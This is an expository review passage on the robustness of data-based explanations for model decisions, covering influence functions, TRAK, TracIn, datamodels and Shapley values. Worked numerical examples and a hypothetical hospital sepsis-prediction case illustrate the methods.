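# Robustness of data-based explanations for model decisions in high-stakes settings

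## What data-based explanations are and what high-stakes decisions ask of them

A data-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's decision by pointing to data: the examples the model learned from, past cases that resemble the present one, or artificial variations of the present case. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' behaviour understandable to people. They matter most where someone must act on a model's output and a mistake would do serious harm. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, count medicine, law and finance among such settings. An explanation is robust if it stays much the same when someone retrains the model or slightly alters the data. A doctor who bases a treatment on an explanation would want to know whether such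 changes would alter it.

### Model, loss, gradient, query

A model is a function that turns an input, such as a patient's measurements, into an output, such as a risk. Its parameters are the function's adjustable numbers. Training sets them using training examples, each of which pairs an input with the correct answer. The loss measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, so it shows which way to move the parameters to reduce the loss. The query is the input whose prediction someone wants explained.

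Fitting a straight line illustrates all of this. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) takes points that follow y = 2x and adds one outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2. A smaller version that can be worked by hand uses the model f(x) = θx, with a single parameter θ, and three training examples: (1, 2), (2, 4) and the outlier (5, 1.2). Let the loss on an example be (y − θx)². Without the outlier, training gives θ = 2, where the loss on both remaining examples is zero. At that value the outlier's gradient is −2 · 5 · (1.2 − 10) = 88. A positive gradient means that a smaller θ would reduce the outlier's loss, so training on all three examples lowers θ to 16/30, or about 0.53.

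For the query x = 3, the model predicts 1.6 when trained on all three examples and 6 when trained on only the first two. The difference of 4.4 is the outlier's leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the model's output for a query after removing one training example and retraining. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that this effect has no upper limit in ordinary least-squares regression, where a single bad point can move the parameters arbitrarily far.

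### Three kinds of explanation under one label

Training-data attribution gives every training example a score for its effect on the model's output. In the standard version, set out by Nguyen and colleagues, the score is the loss on the query after removing the example minus the loss before. A positive score means the example helped the model get this query right, and a negative score means it hurt. If the correct answer for x = 3 is 6, the outlier above scores 0 − 19.36 = −19.36. Retraining a large model once per training example takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate the scores with methods such as influence functions, which use gradients and curvature. Hammoudeh and Lowd caution that the score also depends on the model's architecture, the training algorithm, all the other training examples and even the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

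Retrieval of similar cases instead searches a store of past cases and returns those closest to the query. A nearest-neighbour model also makes its predictions this way. As *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) describes, it finds the k training examples most similar to the query and returns the outcome they had. With any other model, somebody has to choose what "similar" means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes measuring distance between the activations of a neural network's hidden layers, so that two cases count as close if the network represents them alike. One system in the survey *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compares a region of an image with earlier image patches by Euclidean distance. Retrieval is attractive for medicine because doctors already justify treatments to one another by citing cases. But a similarity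 search does not measure whether the retrieved case had any effect on the model, and the case need not have been in the training data.

Sampling-based explanations, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, start from the query. A program makes many variations of it, runs the model on each, and uses the outputs to give every input feature, such as heart rate or temperature, a score. The explanation does not show any former patients, but it still rests on data because the scores depend on which variations the program drew. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) classifies LIME and SHAP as feature attribution, which examines a finished model, and reserves "data attribution" for methods that trace an output back to training.

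The literature has no settled terminology for these explanations, and the term "data-centric" is especially confusing. Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*, call LIME and SHAP data-centric and reserve "model-centric" for explanations they derive from the trained model by logical proof. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *EXMOS*, use the terms almost the other way round. They give SHAP as an example of a model-centric explanation, and their data-centric explanations summarize the training set, including its distributions, outliers and a quality score. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023) likewise applies "data-centric" to charts of the data distribution, while Nguyen and colleagues apply it to training-data attribution.

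Morales and colleagues conclude that data-centric explanations are too brittle for safety-critical use. Bhattacharya and colleagues, who ran studies with 70 and then 30 healthcare experts, conclude that data-centric explanations helped people understand how a model had changed after they edited its training data. These findings are compatible, because the first concerns scores from sampled inputs and the second concerns charts, but the shared label makes them appear to conflict. Terms for robustness also vary, and *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) notes that some authors write "sensitivity" for a similar idea.

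### Three former patients and two minutes

In a hypothetical case, a hospital has trained a model on the records of 40,000 former patients to predict sepsis, a response to infection that damages the body's own organs. On a surgical ward, the model flags a woman of 67, two days after a bowel operation, and puts her risk at 71 per cent. She has a fast pulse, a temperature of 38.3 °C and a blood lactate of 2.6 mmol/L. The screen lists three former patients as the grounds for the prediction and gives each a score. The score is how many percentage points lower the woman's predicted risk would be if that patient's record had been left out of training. Patient A scores 0.6, Patient B 0.5 and Patient C 0.4. A doctor with other people waiting has two minutes to decide whether to start antibiotics, order more tests or dismiss the alert.

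The doctor has good reason to want grounds, because hospitals have had uneven results with models of this kind. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that independent validation of the widely deployed Epic Sepsis Model found a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a positive predictive value of 12 per cent, which means the model missed two thirds of the cases and roughly seven in eight of its alerts were false. The same review describes a better record for another system, TREWS. In a study of over 590,000 patient encounters, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower where clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than where alerts went unaddressed. This comparison is only suggestive, since patients whose alerts get attention may differ from the rest in other ways. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic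 Clinical Data*, a systematic review, concludes that the benefit may depend heavily on a clinician's timely confirmation. The three former patients are on the screen to help the doctor decide whether to confirm the alert.

The three patients might give the doctor information about this one trained model, or about the training procedure, which would have produced a slightly different model with another random seed. If they had come from a similarity search on age and temperature, they would give information about the hospital's archive and hardly any about the model. The doctor cannot tell from the screen which of these applies.

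The hospital can check these scores by retraining the model. Suppose it deletes Patient A's record, trains again with everything else unchanged, and gets a risk of 70.4 per cent. The fall of 0.6 points matches Patient A's score. Scores are accurate if they predict what happens when someone actually removes the training examples. Accurate scores don't show that the model is right about the woman, because a false alarm can also have a perfectly accurate attribution.

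To test stability, the hospital keeps every record and retrains the model with a new random seed. If Patient A's score drops to 0.1 and two people who weren't on the first list are at the top of the new one, the attribution is unstable, and the doctor has no reason to prefer one list to the other.

Relevance depends on what the doctor has to decide, here whether an infection has started in the woman's abdomen. Patients A and B are relevant because both developed an abdominal infection after bowel surgery. Patient C had pneumonia and shares little with the woman beyond the ward code on the record, so C is not relevant to this decision.

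An explanation can be accurate, stable or relevant without having the other two properties, so a developer who has measured one has not measured the others. If the model relies on ward codes, deleting Patient C's record may lower the predicted risk by 0.4 points in every training run. C's place on the list is then accurate and stable, but it is very useful only to the engineer who maintains the model and of no use to the surgeon treating the patient. Now suppose a fourth former patient's course matched the woman's in every detail, making it the precedent any surgeon would pick. If the archive holds three hundred patients much like that one, removing the one record barely changes the prediction, so a high score for it would be relevant but inaccurate. A search on raw age, temperature and lactate returns the same people however often the hospital retrains the model, because the search doesn't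 use the model. Its results are perfectly stable but may be quite wrong about what shaped the prediction. Finally, two training runs can produce different lists that are both accurate, as confirmed by deleting records and retraining with the same seed, even though the explanation is unstable because the list changes between runs.

The doctor might see different names if the laboratory had reported a lactate of 2.7, or if a clerk had corrected one old record. Such a change is not in itself a fault, even though a stable list would be preferable, because the model's reasoning may have changed too. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits first on whether a certain feature exceeds 3. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. A correct explanation has to change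 between them. The list is at fault if it changes when the model's reasoning does not, or the reverse.

Lastly, the doctor has to be able to use the list within the two minutes, and doctors may not be the right audience for it. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in high-risk areas, about half of them in health, and concluded that developers, more than users, are the key group for training-data attribution. In their follow-up survey of 31 developers, respondents wanted reliable and stable explanations. Ten interviews are too few to settle who needs what, but they give some reason to doubt that a method built for debugging will also help doctors treat patients.

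### High stakes and short time

A setting is high-stakes when wrong decisions have grave consequences. Morales and colleagues give healthcare, counter-terrorism and the management of nuclear facilities as examples. Time-criticality is another matter. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, who worked on displays for the engineers monitoring the Space Shuttle's engines, call a context time-critical when the value of the outcomes falls significantly with delay. They write the expected utility of taking action A after a delay t as

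EU(A, t) = Σⱼ p(Hⱼ | E) · u(A, Hⱼ, t)

where the Hⱼ are the possible states of the system, p(Hⱼ | E) is the probability of each given the evidence E, and u is the worth of the result. The formula keeps the two properties apart. Stakes appear in how much u differs between a good action and a bad one, and time-criticality in how steeply u falls as t grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman has sepsis with probability 0.71 and that an hour's delay lowers the worth of treating it from 0.9 to 0.8. Waiting the hour then costs 0.71 × 0.1 = 0.071, before counting anything the doctor might learn in the meantime.

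A decision is time-critical here if a person must make it before they can check the grounds of a recommendation at leisure. A loan refusal is high-stakes but not time-critical. A family can lose a house over it, but the bank loses little by taking another day, and an analyst can go through the grounds line by line. When a navigation app picks a lane just before a junction, the driver has only seconds to decide, but almost nothing is at risk. Sepsis decisions are both high-stakes and time-critical, though less urgent than the two minutes in the invented case suggest. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* (De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues, 2026) reports that current guidelines call for immediate antibiotics in septic shock and for antibiotics ideally within one hour in probable sepsis. Where sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, the guidelines allow up to three hours for a focused assessment. The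 review finds mixed evidence for strict one-hour targets. In the invented case, the doctor's workload, more than the disease, sets the two-minute limit, but the decision is still time-critical because the doctor cannot check the grounds at leisure.

*Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a field guide, recommends explanations that are quick to compute and simple to read when time is short. For weighty decisions, it recommends explanations that are faithful to the model and can be inspected in depth, including after something has gone wrong. It also notes that few methods are designed for either situation. What helps people who have plenty of time may not help people in a hurry. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that time pressure changed how the forms of assistance compared. Under pressure, people who saw the AI's advice at the start became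 significantly faster than those who saw it only after giving their own first answer.

Morales and colleagues conflate high stakes with time pressure when they recommend explanations proved from the model alone for "split-second decision making". Their experiment used a public dataset of breast-cancer diagnoses, which are high-stakes decisions but not ones that doctors make in a split second. No human users took part, and the paper calls for studies with people. The results bear on whether an explanation deserves trust when the stakes are high, but don't show whether anyone could use it under time pressure.

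## How a training example gets a score

Patient A's score of 0.6 in the sepsis case is a prediction about a model the hospital may never train, one fitted to the 39,999 records other than Patient A's. Computing exact scores for all 40,000 records would require another training run for each one. Most attribution methods are designed to avoid those runs, and several do so by measuring a somewhat different quantity.

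### From a deleted record to a formula

Write z₁, …, zₙ for the training examples, L(z, θ) for the loss on example z at parameters θ, and q for the query together with its correct answer. Training picks the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

Let θ̂₋ᵢ be the parameters that training would pick without zᵢ. The leave-one-out effect of zᵢ on the query's loss is then

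LOO(zᵢ, q) = L(q, θ̂₋ᵢ) − L(q, θ̂).

As before, a positive value means that zᵢ helped. Other outputs, such as the predicted risk in the sepsis case, can replace the loss.

An influence function estimates this difference from θ̂ alone. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study outliers, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to modern machine learning. The derivation replaces deletion, which is all or nothing, with a weight that can vary smoothly. Give zᵢ an extra weight ε in the training objective and let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimize

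R(θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ).

At ε = 0 this is ordinary training. Since zᵢ already carries a weight of 1/n inside R, setting ε = −1/n deletes it.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this holds for every value of ε:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate both sides with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The first term gives H · dθ̂/dε, where H is the Hessian of R, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves around θ̂. The second term gives ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) and a remainder that vanishes at ε = 0. Therefore

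dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂).

Multiplying this rate by the change in weight, −1/n, estimates how far the parameters move when zᵢ goes:

θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂).

By the chain rule, the query's loss changes by roughly its own gradient times that movement, which gives the score:

LOO(zᵢ, q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂).

The two gradients measure whether the training example and the query would move the parameters in the same direction. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for how much the other examples constrain the parameters. If many of them constrain a parameter, curvature in that direction is high and removing one example changes it little. Koh and Liang show why this factor matters with a logistic regression (a simple model that outputs a probability) that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, the formula without H⁻¹ counts every 7 in the training set as helpful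 and every 1 as harmful, because no pixel has a negative value. With H⁻¹, many of the harmful training images are 7s.

The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives, that training reaches its single minimum, and that the Hessian is invertible. If a model violates any of these assumptions, the formula may have no clear meaning. The derivation also treats a change of 1/n in weight as infinitely small, and this approximation causes problems even in the simplest models.

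### A model with one number

Suppose a model is a single number θ, fitted to the training values 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimizing the total loss, where the loss on each value y is L(y, θ) = ½(y − θ)². The best fit is the mean, θ̂ = 4. Without the 10, the best fit is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss on 10 is −(10 − 4) = −6 and the Hessian is 1. The estimated movement is ¼ · 1 · (−6) = −1.5, which puts the model at 2.5 instead of 2. Now suppose the query's correct value is 5. Its loss is ½ · 1² = 0.5 with the full training set and ½ · 3² = 4.5 without the 10, a rise of 4.0. The query's gradient at θ = 4 is −1, so the formula gives ¼ · (−1) · (−6) = 1.5. The same calculation for every training value gives:

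| Value removed | Model after retraining | Estimated model | Actual change in the query's loss | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.75 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 4.50 | −0.44 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 4.25 | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.50 | +4.00 | +1.50 |

The estimates rank the four values correctly. They are tolerable for the three ordinary values but badly wrong for the most important one, even though this model satisfies every condition about minima and Hessians.

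The estimate falls short by 2.5 because of two errors. First, the formula divides by the curvature of the full training set, but removing the 10 also removes a quarter of that curvature. The model therefore moves by 2, not the 1.5 that the formula predicts. Second, the formula treats the query's loss as a straight line with slope −1, but the loss gets steeper as the model moves away from 5. Even with the correct movement of 2, the formula would predict a rise of only 2.0.

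*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the first error by replacing H with the Hessian of the remaining examples. This is equivalent to taking one step of Newton's method (a standard way to find a minimum from gradient and curvature) on the reduced training set. For logistic regression and similar models, it only requires dividing the old estimate by 1 − hᵢ, where the leverage hᵢ is the example's share of the curvature. In the four-number case, hᵢ is ¼, so the corrected estimate is 1.5 ÷ ¾ = 2, which is exactly right. Computing the query's loss at the corrected model, instead of estimating it with the straight line, then removes the second error.

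The understatement also occurs with real data. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on image, sound and email data and removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training set at a time. The ordinary formula typically understated the effect, while the rescaled one stayed close to the result of retraining. The gap shrank when examples far outnumbered parameters. This agrees with the classical theory, recounted in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026), that leave-one-out effects converge to influence functions as the number of examples grows. A hospital with 40,000 records has enough examples for the ordinary formula to work well on a model of a hundred parameters, but not on a large neural network.

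### Making the formula computable

A model with 100 parameters has a 100 by 100 Hessian, which any computer can invert immediately. The Hessian of a language model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many for anyone to store, let alone invert.

The usual way round this begins with the order of multiplication. The score needs only the product s = H⁻¹∇L(q, θ̂), known as an inverse-Hessian-vector product. A program can compute s once for a query and then multiply it with each training example's gradient in turn. It can also find s without ever writing H down, because multiplying H by a given vector takes about as long as computing a gradient. One method that Koh and Liang use starts from the vector v = ∇L(q, θ̂) and repeats

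rⱼ = v + (I − H) rⱼ₋₁

until r settles at H⁻¹v. With a single parameter, H = 0.5 and v = 1, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, heading for 2. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that large models often need thousands of such repetitions.

Many settings of a neural network's parameters fit the training data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions. The curvature in those directions is zero, and H has no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before it reaches a minimum, and the curvature can be negative at the point where they stop. The standard remedy is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, an approximation of H whose curvature is never negative, and to apply damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. The formula then uses (G + λI)⁻¹.

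Damping stops a nearly flat direction from dominating the score. A gradient of 1 divided by a curvature of 0.001 gives 1,000, but adding λ = 0.1 to the curvature reduces the result to about 9.9. Damping also shrinks real effects. In the four-number example, λ = 0.5 cuts the estimated movement from 1.5 to 1.0, although the true movement is 2. Kreer, Wu and colleagues point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2026) that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. The damped formula therefore no longer approximates retraining without that penalty, and Bae and colleagues have described the proximal objective that it approximates instead.

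Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, makes G small enough to invert. It first ignores any interaction between layers of the network, which leaves one block of curvature per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for the weights is a product of two things, the signals entering the layer and the error signals at its output. K-FAC assumes that these are statistically independent, so that the block splits into two much smaller matrices:

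G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S.

Here A holds the average products of the incoming signals with one another, S does the same for the error signals, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has about a million parameters, so its full block has about 10¹² entries, while A and S together have about two million. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so a program can invert A and S separately.

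The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, fixes part of this problem. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one from the gradients themselves, whereas K-FAC multiplies one number from A by one from S. Damping then adds λ to each measured value. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest earlier application they knew of had 300 million. They included only the parameters of the multilayer perceptron layers, so the scores leave out an example's effect on the attention layers.

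EK-FAC assumes a Kronecker structure that distorts the curvature, and more data can't remove the resulting error. Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian. They let the trained parameters drift slightly under random noise, record the losses, and compute the covariance between the loss on the training example and the loss on the query. If the two losses rise and fall together, the example was helpful. For the 10 and the query in the four-number model, when parameters are drawn with probability proportional to e raised to minus the total loss, this covariance is 1.53, still far from 4.0. It equals the influence estimate of 1.5 plus a small correction for curvature in the losses. This method also has errors, because drawing representative samples around a large network's parameters is notoriously hard.

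### Compressing the gradients

Another way to make the matrix smaller is to shorten the gradients before building it. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, begin by replacing the network with its straight-line approximation around the trained parameters. A classifier then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, for which statisticians have had a good leave-one-out formula since 1981. Next, TRAK multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which squeezes millions of numbers into perhaps a few thousand. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve the products between vectors, and those products are what the score depends on. With φ for a shortened gradient and Φ for the table of them over the training set, the scores from one model are

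τ(q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q,

where Q holds, for each training example, one minus the probability that the model gives the correct answer. An example that the model already gets right with near certainty thus scores close to zero. TRAK finally averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets small scores to zero.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the error from each of TRAK's shortcuts for models with fewer parameters than examples. It finds that the leave-one-out formula adds negligible error and the straight-line approximation adds substantial error, though highly influential examples still stand out from uninfluential ones. Projection can also add significant error, and with too few dimensions TRAK may fail to find the influential examples at all. A user who shrinks the projection to save memory therefore risks leaving influential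 examples out of the top of the list, which is the part that a doctor would see.

TrackStar applies the same projected-gradient strategy to language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups it with TRAK because both rest on a Gauss-Newton approximation of the Hessian. The paper examines which loss to differentiate, a choice all these formulas leave open. Language models train on cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct next word or word fragment. Its gradient is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is therefore a hundred times smaller, even if that word states the fact the query is about. Yu and colleagues recommend the log-odds version. This departs from the derivation, which requires the gradient of the training loss, so the case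 for it has to rest on experiments.

### Following the training run

The formulas so far look only at where training ended. TracIn looks at the steps along the way. When gradient descent takes a step of size η on example z, the query's loss falls by roughly η ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ), evaluated at the parameters of that moment. TracIn adds up these products over training, or in practice over a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints:

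TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ).

TracIn needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but it does not estimate the leave-one-out effect. Suppose the four-number model starts at 0 and takes three steps with η = 0.5, each using all four values in equal shares. It moves to 2, then 3, then 3.5. For the query with correct value 5, TracIn gives the 10 a score of 11.0, the 3 a score of 2.25, the 2 a score of 1.0 and the 1 a score of −0.25. The 2 and the 3 get positive scores because they pulled the model up from 0 towards 5 early in training. Their leave-one-out effects are negative because the model would have ended closer to 5 without them. Each result is correct for what it measures, but a reader who confuses the two will draw the wrong conclusion about the 2 and the 3.

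Unrolled differentiation also follows the run but keeps track of what later steps do to an earlier contribution. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, define the target as the change in the query's final loss if training had skipped z at one particular step t, with everything else as before. For stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters on small batches of examples, the estimate is

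ηₜ ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁)] ∇L(z, θₜ),

where T is the last step and each H is the Hessian at its own step. The bracket carries the early disturbance forward through the rest of training.

The four numbers show how much the bracket matters. Skipping the 10 in the first step leaves the model at 0.75 instead of 2. Each of the two later steps halves the gap, so the final model is 3.19 instead of 3.5 and the query's loss is 0.52 higher. The unrolled formula estimates this increase at 0.47. TracIn gives 6.25 because it doesn't account for the later steps closing most of the gap.

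Computing the whole bracket for a long run takes a lot of compute. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as roughly constant within each, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints. MAGIC instead replays the recorded run with the same data order and random choices, and differentiates through it exactly. The remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation, and it is serious for large effects, as the four-number table showed.

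The formula also has to match the optimizer, the rule by which training updates the parameters. Deng and colleagues observe that existing methods assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which carries momentum from step to step and scales each parameter's update separately. Their corrected version agreed more closely with actual retraining in all four of their settings. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left after an example was used, so examples used early in training are the hardest to score.

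### Retraining on many subsets

With enough computing power, a developer can do without derivatives. Datamodels, a method of Ilyas and colleagues that Park and colleagues use as a benchmark, start from many random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data. The developer trains a model on each, records its output f for the query, and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were present:

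minimize over β: (1/m) Σⱼ (βᵀ1_{Sⱼ} − f(q; Sⱼ))² + λ‖β‖₁.

Here 1_{Sⱼ} is a list of ones and zeros that marks the members of Sⱼ, the weight βᵢ is the score of example i, and the last term pushes small weights to zero. Without the last term, a regression on the predictions from all six possible pairs in the four-number model gives each value a weight of half its size, so the 10 gets 5. According to these weights, replacing a 3 with the 10 in a training set of two raises the prediction by 3.5, which is exactly how much it changes. For real models, the regression may need tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs.

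Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf values average an example's marginal contribution over subsets. Let v(S) be the output, or more often the test accuracy, of a model trained on S. The contribution of example i to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The leave-one-out effect considers only the case where S contains everybody else. The Shapley value, borrowed from game theory, averages first within each size of S and then over all sizes:

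Shapleyᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If v is the prediction of the four-number model, and a model without data predicts 0, the 10 has a leave-one-out effect of 2, a Banzhaf value of 4 and a Shapley value of 4.67. The Shapley value is the highest because it puts a quarter of its weight on the empty set, where adding the 10 moves the prediction from 0 to 10.

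This difference matters for near-duplicates. A patient with three hundred near-duplicates in the archive has a leave-one-out effect close to zero, but their Shapley value can still be sizeable because they may be the only patient of that kind in small subsets. Shapley values also add up to v of the whole training set minus v of the empty set, which makes them natural for dividing payment among the people who supplied data. That property is of little use to a doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics.

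### The linear datamodelling score

Methods that estimate different quantities need a common test, and Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodelling score. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, often half its size, trains models on each and records the output for the query. The attribution method then predicts each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The result is the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which compares only their order:

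LDS(τ, q) = ρ({f(q; Sⱼ)}, {Σ_{i∈Sⱼ} τᵢ}).

A value of 1 means the method put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means its order had no relation to the right one. In their main experiments, Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, trained five models on each to average out random variation, and took the mean over 2,000 queries.

With the prediction as the output, the influence scores for the four numbers are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1.5. Their sums put all six pairs in the right order, so the LDS is 1, even though each score understates the effect of a removal by a quarter. With the query's loss as the output, the LDS drops to 0.77. The sums rank the pair (3, 10) as best for the query, but that pair gives a prediction of 6.5, which is too high, while (1, 10) gives 5.5, closer to the correct value of 5.

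A high LDS is therefore good evidence that a method can rank large changes to the training data, but weaker evidence that its score for one patient's record is accurate. LDS ignores the size of the scores, and it tests the removal of half the archive, whereas the score on the doctor's screen refers to the removal of one record. A method could have a high LDS and still get the top three records wrong.

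In the following table, "final weights" means the trained parameters of one model. Every method also needs the training data.

| Method | Quantity estimated | Access needed | Main approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Effect of removing one example | One retraining per example | None, apart from randomness in training |
| Influence function | Leave-one-out effect | Final weights | Straight line in the example's weight |
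| K-FAC and EK-FAC influence | Damped influence, with the parameters held near their trained values | Final weights | Independent layers and Kronecker-factored curvature |
| Bayesian influence function | Covariance of losses around the trained parameters | Final weights, plus sampling near them | Finite and possibly biased sampling |
| TRAK | Leave-one-out effect, averaged over models | Final weights of several models | Linearized network and projected gradients |
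| TrackStar | Influence from compressed gradients | Final weights | Gauss-Newton curvature and projected gradients |
| TracIn | Credit for lowering the query's loss during training | Checkpoints | Ignores how later steps alter earlier contributions |
| SOURCE | Effect of removal, followed through training | Checkpoints | Constant curvature and gradients within each segment |
| MAGIC | Exact derivative of one training run | A run that can be replayed | Straight line in the example's weight |
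| Datamodels | Average effect within random subsets | Many retrainings | Effects of examples add up |
| Data Shapley | Marginal contribution, averaged equally over subset sizes | Many retrainings | A sample of subsets stands in for all |
| Data Banzhaf | Marginal contribution, averaged equally over subsets | Many retrainings | A sample of subsets stands in for all |

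## Whether the explanation describes the model, its training or a sample

A screen beside the sepsis alert could show three statements, all of which could be true. The first is that the woman's predicted risk would be 72 per cent if her lactate were 2.7 instead of 2.6. This describes the finished model, and anyone who has the model can check it without knowing how the hospital produced it. The second is that her predicted risk would be 70.4 per cent if the hospital had left Patient A out of training, which describes the training procedure. The third is that Patient A was 66 and had the same operation as the woman. This describes a record, and would be true even if the hospital had never trained a model.

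What a score can describe depends partly on what the analyst can access. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish three situations. An analyst who has the training algorithm can retrain on other data, so the scores describe the algorithm. An analyst who has saved checkpoints can describe one training run. An analyst who downloads a model from a public platform has only its final parameters and, in the case they consider, the training data, so the scores can at best describe the finished model. Training twice on the same data can give two different models, so Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that statements about the training procedure should concern the whole distribution of models it can produce.

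A score also applies to only one query. In the model that fits a single number to 1, 2, 3 and 10, removing the 3 lowers the loss by 0.28 for a query whose correct value is 5, but raises it by 0.39 for a query whose correct value is 3. The same training point therefore harms one of the model's predictions and helps another. Patient A's score of 0.6 likewise gives the doctor no information about the next patient.

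### Two training sets, one model

The argument that attribution does not describe the model starts from the premise that an explanation of a model's decision should depend only on the model and the input, because nothing else takes part in the decision. If that is true, and attribution scores also depend on the training set and the algorithm, then attribution does not explain the decision.

The single-number model shows that identical models can have different attribution scores. Fitting it to 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives 4, and so does fitting it to 3, 4, 4 and 5. The two resulting models give the same answer to every query, so no test of their behaviour could distinguish them. But the 10 dominates the first attribution, because removing it moves the model to 2, while removing any other example from that set moves it by at most 1. No example dominates the second attribution, since removing the 3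 moves the model to 4.33, removing the 5 moves it to 3.67, and removing either 4 leaves it unchanged.

Leave-one-out effects also depend on the training algorithm. Suppose the developer fits the set 3, 4, 4, 5 by minimizing absolute errors instead of squared ones. The best fit is then the median, which is still 4, and it stays at 4 whichever single value the developer removes. Every leave-one-out effect is now zero, even though the training set and the finished model are the same as before.

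However, the value 3 is in both training sets, and removing it moves the model to 4.33 in both cases, so for any query its score is the same under either set. In the influence formula, the gradients depend only on the finished parameters, the query and the training example being scored. The rest of the training set affects the score only through its size and the curvature, which are the same for both sets here. A score can therefore partly describe how this model responds to a training example, while the training set determines which examples are scored.

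The premise that an explanation should depend only on the model and the input is easier to dispute, because some "why" questions are about origins. Suppose the laboratory reported 1.0 and a clerk typed 10. Correcting the entry would change the model from 4 to 1.75. An explanation restricted to the finished model could not reveal this error, because the training set 3, 4, 4, 5, which has no such error, also gives 4. An auditor who wants to repair the model needs to know which training set produced it.

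A defender of the premise could answer that the clerk's error explains why the hospital has this model, not why the model made its decision about a given patient. That seems right, but it only shows that there are two legitimate questions. The auditor wants to know how the hospital came to have a model that puts this woman's risk at 71 per cent, while the doctor wants to know which of her measurements led the model to that figure and whether they justify treatment. The argument is therefore a strong objection to showing attribution scores to the doctor, but a weak one to giving them to the auditor. A logical proof about the finished model satisfies the premise by construction, but it won't help the auditor find the clerk's error.

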